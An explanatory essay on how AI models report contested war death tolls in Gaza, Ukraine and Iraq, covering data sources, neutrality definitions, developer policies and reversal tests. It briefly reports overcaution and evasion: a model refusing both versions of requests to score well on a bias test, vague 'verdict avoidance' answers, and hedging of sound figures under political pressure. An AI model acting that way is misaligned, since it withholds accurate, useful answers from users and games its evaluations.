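They called a ratio of four indirect deaths per direct death conservative because estimates for earlier wars ran from three to 15. But ratios differ widely between wars. Spagat and colleagues point out that only 281 of the 13,517 deaths in the Kosovo Memory Book were indirect, and that in Yemen between 2015 and 2019 combat caused about two-thirds of excess deaths, or roughly one indirect death for every two direct ones. They chose these examples to support their case, and in some poorer countries disease has killed far more people than weapons. The examples still show that nobody could have known Gaza's ratio without collecting data there.

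The household survey later found about one excess non-violent death for every nine violent ones up to early January 2025. Together, these come to about 84,000 deaths by then, six months after the letter appeared and less than half of its 186,000. The letter's figure also included deaths that would come months or years later, which the survey couldn't measure.

Very high death rates among the sick don't contradict the survey. About 40 per cent of Gaza's dialysis patients had died or left the territory, but there were only 1,000 to 2,000 such patients before the war, so this would add at most about 800 deaths.

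A fixed ratio also gives absurd results when a count is revised. If the ministry confirms another 1,000 violent deaths from 2023, the projection rises by 5,000, even though no one's access to food or medicine has changed. The same ratio applied to the current total would give about 374,000 deaths.

A model needn't mention the projection to someone who hasn't heard of it. If a user asks about the 186,000, it could say:

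> That figure is a projection from a 2024 letter in *The Lancet*, which assumed four indirect deaths for every violent one. A later survey found far fewer indirect deaths by January 2025, but nobody knows how many there will be in the long run.

### Totals that rise during a ceasefire

Since the ceasefire, most of the rise in the ministry's total has come from recovered bodies and newly approved cases, not from new killings.

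The figures for autumn 2026 come from Palestine News Network's *1,369 Palestinians Killed in Gaza Since Cease-Fire Took Effect, Medical Sources Say* (2026), WAFA's *Gaza death toll rises to 74,498 amid continued Israeli ceasefire breaches* (2026), Anadolu and WAFA's December report:

| Date in 2026 | Total deaths | Killed since the ceasefire |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September | 73,783 | 1,369 |
| 22 October | 74,498 | Not given here |
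| 26 November | 74,772 | 1,705 |
| 5 December | 74,812 | 1,739 |

Between 12 September and 26 November the total rose by 989, but only 336 people were newly killed. Over the next nine days it rose by 40, almost exactly the sum of 34 new killings and eight recovered bodies. Old cases are apparently added in batches, so no fixed correction can convert a rise in the total into a number of new deaths. A model asked how many people have died since the ceasefire should use the separate count of 1,739.

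Bodies still under the rubble are harder to allow for. Fabian reports a Hamas figure of about 10,000. Adding it to the total could count some deaths twice, because families have been able to report relatives as buried there, and the committee may already have approved some of those deaths.

Deaths added late to the total also affect the civilian share. Dividing the number of fighters killed in a period by the rise in the total over the same months makes the civilian share look higher than it was, because the rise includes earlier deaths. A model should therefore give the date of each figure it uses, and should not combine a count of fighters from one year with a total from another without saying so.

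### A full answer

If a user asks "How many people have been killed in Gaza?", a model could reply:

Gaza's health ministry, part of the Hamas government, had recorded 74,812 deaths by 5 December 2026. The true number is probably higher. An independent survey estimated about 75,000 violent deaths by early January 2025, possibly 10,000 fewer or 20,000 more, compared with about 49,000 in the ministry's records. The ministry has since added some missed deaths, but thousands of bodies may still be under rubble. The ministry's total includes both civilians and fighters. Israeli military sources estimated in January 2026 that about 25,000 of the dead were fighters, while an Israeli intelligence database listed about 8,900 in May 2025. On either figure, most of the dead were civilians. The total leaves out most deaths from hunger and disease, which no independent survey has measured since January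 2025.

The opening sentence gives the newest count, its date and the body that produced it, and "recorded" marks it as a documented count.

Besides the old undercount, a rough sum supports the answer's "probably higher". The survey's interval for January 2025 starts at 63,600, and the ministry attributed about 17,300 deaths in 2025 to Israeli attacks. If those deaths all occurred that year, as seems likely, the total is about 81,000, not counting anyone killed in 2026. The answer leaves this sum out because the two sources may not be fully compatible.

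The survey's estimate appears next to the ministry's figure for the same period so that the reader can see the gap. The clause about missed deaths is there because a reader might otherwise assume that today's total has the same gap. The rubble is mentioned because bodies recovered from it may keep adding to the number even if the killing stops.

The answer gives two figures for fighters killed because both come from Israeli sources but differ by a factor of nearly three. Their dates matter because they are eight months apart. The sentence that follows makes clear that most of the dead were civilians by either figure, since a reader might otherwise think the disagreement leaves this open.

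The last sentence keeps the reader from taking 74,812 as the total number of deaths the war caused. The word "most" is there because the ministry may have recorded some deaths from illness as war deaths. The answer leaves out the share of women and children because many readers would mistake it for the civilian share.

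## Impartiality and the risk of appearing partisan

If a chatbot says that Gaza's official death toll is probably too low and that most of the dead were civilians, some supporters of Israel will call it biased. If it adds that thousands of the dead were fighters and that the health ministry belongs to the Hamas government, some supporters of the Palestinians will also call it biased. Both groups may want a neutral model but mean different things by "neutral".

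### Three meanings of neutrality

A model could apply the same rules of evidence to every party, give every party equal space, or try to make every party see it as fair. One answer may do all three when the evidence is evenly divided, but otherwise these aims conflict.

President Zelensky put Ukrainian military deaths at about 50,000 when a list of names already had nearly 100,000. A model that applies the same rules to both sides should call his figure far too low, as it should Russia's figure for its own dead. A model that gives equal space would report both Ukrainian figures without saying which is better. A model whose answers are meant to seem fair to Ukraine's supporters might treat the 50,000 as credible, which would give Russia's supporters good reason to complain.

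Applying the same rules to every side is the best starting point for reporting a death toll, because a model can do this without knowing who is asking. Giving every side equal space is hard even to define for a war like Syria's, where the government, several rebel groups, Islamic State and foreign armies all fought. Seeming fair matters too, but whether an answer seems fair depends partly on who reads it.

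### When a party denies the figure

People who favour equal space often rely on an argument like this:

1. A party to the war disputes the figure.
2. If a party disputes a figure, the true number is an open question.
3. A neutral model doesn't take sides on open questions.
4. Saying that one figure has better support is taking a side.
5. So a neutral model must present both claims as equal.

A party that disputes a death toll may not have offered its own figure. Israel's army, for instance, distanced itself from the reported 70,000 deaths in Gaza without giving another number. A model can report that response, but it has no rival figure from the army to include.

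A disputed death toll is not always uncertain. People may dispute a figure because the evidence is unclear, as with the toll at al-Ahli hospital, or only because they don't like it. If every disputed figure were treated as uncertain, any government could cast doubt on any killing by denying it. Suppose an army kills 1,000 people and says it killed nobody, while the other side accurately reports 1,000. A reader who gives both claims equal weight might settle on 500. The other side then has a reason to claim 3,000, which would move the reader to 1,500. Giving both claims equal weight therefore rewards exaggeration and reduces the influence of honest parties.

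The third premise is reasonable for questions about values, such as whether a war is worth the lives lost. But how many people were killed is a factual question, even if nobody has enough evidence to answer it.

The fourth premise is mistaken because supporting a number is not the same as supporting a party. For example, the evidence that supports the Gaza ministry's total as a minimum also refutes the claim by officials in Gaza that 70 per cent of the dead were women and children. Presenting two claims as equal when the evidence favours one of them also takes a side, because it helps the party with the weaker case. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), which describes a method for grading models' answers, lists this false balance among the subtler failures of neutrality.

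A denial does give a model a reason to recheck the figure and to tell the user that a party rejects it. But the model should still say what the evidence supports. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) uses the term "verdict avoidance" for answers that list facts about both sides and end with a line such as "X remains a significant debate". An answer about Russian losses could report the denial without doing this:

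In June 2025, Russia's ambassador in London denied that Russian casualties, including the wounded, had reached a million, but gave no other figure. Russia's own death records show that at least 490,000 of its soldiers had died by September 2026.

### The case for caution

A language model has more reason than a newspaper to be cautious about giving verdicts on disputed death tolls. If one newspaper gets a toll wrong, others may get it right, and the mistakes of different newspapers partly cancel out. A popular model can repeat the same mistake to millions of people, many of whom won't check it elsewhere.

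The model's developers might not notice the mistake if they share the bias behind it. Asking another company's model is a weak check, because both models were probably trained on much of the same text.

Deferring to experts doesn't remove the risk. A model that repeated *The Lancet*'s estimate in late 2006 would have greatly overstated violent deaths in Iraq, and for years one that repeated press figures would have reported double the actual toll in Bosnia.

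An accurate answer does little good if the reader doesn't trust the model. A reader who decides that a model is partisan may ignore it on every subject, including ones where it could have corrected a dangerous mistake.

These are good reasons for a model to name its sources, give ranges and keep attributing a figure until other evidence supports it, but they don't justify treating every pair of competing claims as equally credible. That policy is also a judgment, and if it's wrong, the model will repeat the mistake to the same millions of people. Biased developers could still influence the result by choosing which denials deserve equal space.

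### Why both sides see bias

In September 1982, Christian militiamen massacred civilians in the Sabra and Shatila refugee camps in Beirut, soon after Israeli troops had moved into that part of the city. Vallone, Ross and Lepper, in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), showed 144 Stanford students the same six American television news reports, 36 minutes in total, about the massacre and Israel's responsibility for it. Of these students, 68 described themselves as generally pro-Israeli, 27 as pro-Arab and 49 as neutral or mixed.

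| Average answer | Pro-Israeli | Neutral | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Israel (1 = biased against it, 5 = fair, 9 = biased in its favour) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| Share of references to Israel that were favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| Share of references to Israel that were unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Share of neutral viewers who would become more negative towards Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

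Each side thought the reports favoured the other, a pattern now called the hostile media effect. This was partly because the groups seemed to remember different programmes, but they still disagreed about whether the coverage was fair after Vallone and colleagues adjusted for what the students thought the reports contained. This makes sense if each side is sure that the facts overwhelmingly support it, because an even-handed report will then seem to leave out most of the truth.

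Among partisans, the students who said they knew most about the conflict saw the most bias. Adding detail to a model's answer may therefore not persuade its best-informed critics.

The study had no independent measure of fairness, so it doesn't show that the coverage was fair. The neutral students' answers were closer to the pro-Israeli group's on every question, although the better-informed ones rated the bias about midway between the two sides. The effect also doesn't always appear. In an earlier attempt using articles about the 1980 US presidential election, the researchers found no general tendency to see hostile bias, perhaps because few of the participants felt strongly about the candidates. Many later studies have found the effect on other subjects.

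The Beirut study suggests that partisans on both sides might complain about a report whether it is fair or somewhat slanted. Complaints from both sides therefore may not prove that a story is right, though editors sometimes say they do. An AI developer should check the substance of each complaint, such as an objection that an answer omitted a figure's date, instead of counting the complaints from each side.

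### How people judge models' answers

Americans of different parties sometimes agree about which way a model leans. Stanford's business school describes a study in which more than 10,000 Americans rated how 24 models from eight companies answered 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, they saw nearly all the models as leaning left, and many Democrats agreed. This differs from the hostile media effect, in which each side sees bias against itself, so the answers probably did have some slant. But the questions were mostly about values, whereas a death toll could be accurate and still seem slanted to people who dislike it.

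*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes defining neutrality by how people on opposing sides rate an answer. The definition first rules out any answer that could be changed to please one side more without pleasing the other less. Of the remaining answers, the neutral one is the one with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval.

To test this, the researchers collected 1,600 AI answers on 20 divisive American issues and had 7,434 people rate them. The table shows the raters' average agreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response" on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is neutral and 0.75 means "agree".

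| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, no special instructions | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, no special instructions | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok, no special instructions | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, one paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The balanced answers pleased each side almost as much as answers that took its side, which is encouraging for questions about values. But Stray and colleagues deliberately left out purely factual disputes. Suppose Ukraine's supporters give an answer citing Russia's 490,000 registered military deaths a score of 0.85, and Russia's supporters give it 0.35. If both sides give "estimates vary widely" a score of 0.65, that answer ranks higher under the definition, although they learn almost nothing from it.

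The researchers expect that the need to please both sides will encourage accuracy, but they haven't tested this on factual disputes. Some participants also rejected balance itself, including one who wrote that there "are not two sides of this coin" on school vouchers.

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) measured how much less persuasive a model is when people think it is biased. In December 2025 and January 2026, they had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about a common economic misconception, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that the model's training data favoured the opposing party. The strongest version included a picture of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, beside a politician from that party.

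Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, 28 per cent less (interval 16 to 40). The share of people who completely reversed their view was 34.4 per cent without a warning and 22.1 per cent with the strongest one. People who had seen the warning wrote more and argued more.

The model therefore lost some trust but kept nearly three-quarters of its effect. The warning came before the model wrote anything, so cautious wording could not have prevented the initial suspicion. Politicians may still accuse a model of bias even if it weakens a sound figure to look neutral. None of these experiments asked about war deaths, and all the participants were in the United States, so the effects could be larger or smaller among people whose own families are at risk.

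### What developers and the US government require

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. The document treats truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that only explicit instructions can override. A user's angry tone shouldn't change the death toll the model gives, but a user can ask for a speech defending Russia's position. OpenAI promises never to use its own hidden instructions in ChatGPT to compromise objectivity on purpose. The rule on defaults seems to leave other companies more freedom, so a state broadcaster that builds a chatbot on OpenAI's model could perhaps tell it to prefer the government's figures.

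The objectivity section of OpenAI's 2025 spec tells models to describe significant views fairly but to give them attention according to how much support they have. This is closer to applying the same rules to every view than to giving every view equal space. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company also clarified in August 2026 how models should handle false or unsupported premises. If someone asks why Gaza's health ministry invented most of the deaths it reported, the model should correct the premise before discussing the ministry's real errors.

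Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks Claude to be even-handed and to earn a reputation for fairness across the political spectrum. It also rules out false balance and tells Claude to state clear evidence plainly, even when some people won't welcome it. Claude should therefore say that 50,000 is too low a figure for Ukrainian military deaths. It should give the range of estimates for al-Ahli without favoring one, because the evidence there is thin.

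In Anthropic's test of even-handedness, published in November 2025, a model answers pairs of requests from opposing political positions, and another model grades whether the two answers are equally good. This works well for essays on tax policy. But if one essay argued that Gaza's health ministry overstated violent deaths and another that it understated them, the two could score well if they were equally persuasive, even if one had to misuse the evidence. Stray and colleagues also criticise AI companies' tests for covering only the American liberal–conservative divide and not checking the results with people.

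*NewsBench* (2026) reduces this problem by setting different standards for different types of request. Its neutrality test is limited to American politics, but the same types occur in questions about war deaths:

| Type of request | Example | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | How many Russian soldiers have died? | The best-supported figure, with its date and source |
| Directed | Write a speech defending Ukraine's figure | The speech, without invented evidence |
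| Loaded | Why does Gaza's ministry invent deaths? | A correction of the premise, then the known errors |
| Normative | Should Ukraine publish its losses? | Arguments on both sides |

A July 2025 US executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires models that federal agencies buy to be truthful, to acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory, and not to favour ideological dogmas. In December 2025, Reuters reported that the government would also require vendors to measure political bias.

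An agency's chatbot can follow the order and still report that a death toll is too low. The order calls for neutrality between ideologies and does not require equal treatment of well-supported and poorly supported numbers. But officials may treat an unwelcome figure as ideological, and a vendor that fears losing a contract might then hedge that figure more than the evidence warrants.

### Pressure over which figures to cite

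American officials have already tried to discourage the use of the Gaza health ministry's figures. In October 2023, President Biden said he had "no confidence" in them but gave no other figure. The State Department had cited the ministry in a public report in March 2023. Two weeks after Biden's remark, a senior State Department official said the real toll might be even higher than the ministry's. The *Wall Street Journal* reported around the same time that US intelligence agencies were growing more confident in the ministry's numbers.

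In June 2024, the U.S. House of Representatives voted 269 to 144 to bar the State Department from using its funds to cite the Gaza Health Ministry's figures. The vote was on an amendment to an annual spending bill and did not by itself make the ban law.

Supporters of the ban had some reason for concern. Hamas is a warring party, and the ministry's records had been at their worst that spring. But nobody else was keeping a comparable running count, so under the ban the department's reports would have had to omit a current total or give one without naming its source. The ban would also have applied regardless of what later checks found. An even-handed rule would restrict unchecked figures from every warring party and allow their use once good evidence supported them.

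Similar pressure exists outside the United States. In 2022, a Russian court declared a published list of dead soldiers classified, which made it legally harder to cite. A ruling or a vote can affect what a company dares to publish, but it doesn't show that a number is wrong. If a user asks whether the Gaza figures are reliable, a model can mention Biden's doubts as part of the history, then report the results of later checks.

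### Swapping the parties

A reversal test shows whether a model applies the same rules to both sides. The tester swaps the parties in a claim, keeps the evidence the same, including the source's track record, and checks whether the model's wording changes. For example, if the tester replaces Russia's defence ministry with Ukraine's, the tester must also give Ukraine's ministry the Russian ministry's history of understating its own losses.

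People can also use the test on real claims from opposing sides, if the claims rest on similar evidence:

| War | One claim | A claim from another side | Wording that fits both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Russia's government: 5,937 of its soldiers dead (September 2022) | Ukraine's president: about 50,000 of its soldiers dead (July 2026) | The government gave this figure, but other evidence shows it was far too low. |
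| Gaza | Israeli military sources: about 25,000 fighters killed (January 2026) | Officials of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, via an analyst: about 6,500 fighters lost (December 2024) | These officials gave this estimate but published no names to support it. |
| Iraq | Iraq's health minister: 100,000 to 150,000 violent deaths (November 2006) | Just Foreign Policy, a US campaign group: 1,168,058 violent deaths (January 2008) | This is a projection, not a count. |

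A model fails to be impartial if it writes that Russia "admitted to only 5,937 deaths" but that Ukraine "has lost 50,000 soldiers", or if it states an Israeli figure for Gaza as fact but introduces the Palestinian one with "claims". Repeating "Hamas-run" with every figure from Gaza's health ministry is a similar fault.

A model can pass the test and still reach different verdicts on the two claims. Later surveys of Iraq fit the minister's range much better than the campaign group's million, so a model should call both figures projections and then say which one the surveys better support.

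Sometimes a model should use different wording for each side's death toll from the start. "Mostly unverified" is fair for the 90 civilian deaths that Russian authorities reported in occupied parts of Ukraine in October 2026, but not for the 72 deaths at Komyshuvakha, where UN monitors could check. If the monitors had been able to visit the occupied territory but not Komyshuvakha, the model should have described the Komyshuvakha deaths as "mostly unverified" instead.

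Abboud and colleagues applied the same kind of swap to their invented violations of international law. On their 15-point scale, where a higher score means less equal treatment, the seven models averaged 5.24 for Russia and Ukraine, 4.85 for Israel and Palestine, and 3.13 for Greece and Turkey. Part of each score is noise, since the answers also changed when the researchers reworded only a prompt's first sentence. Swapping the countries added 1.24 points to this noise for countries in tension or at war, and 0.57 for the controls.

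A difference between two single answers means very little, so anyone testing how a model reports death tolls needs to ask each version of the question many times. If a model writes "claims" in 14 of 20 answers about one party and 6 of 20 about the other, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 40.

Even with many runs, a model can pass the test by being equally unhelpful to everyone. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest score in Abboud and colleagues' main test partly because it often refused both versions of a request. A model that said "figures are disputed" about every war would also do well, as would one that repeated every government's count of its own dead, since it would be wrong about Russia and Ukraine in the same way. Evaluators therefore have to check separately whether the answers are accurate and useful.

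The test also can't detect gaps in the evidence. If investigators can work on only one side of a front line, a model may describe their findings consistently and still say almost nothing about the other side's dead. Swapping names in English can't show whether the model gives different tolls in Hebrew and Arabic, as GPT-3.5 did. To check that, a tester has to keep the parties the same and change the language.
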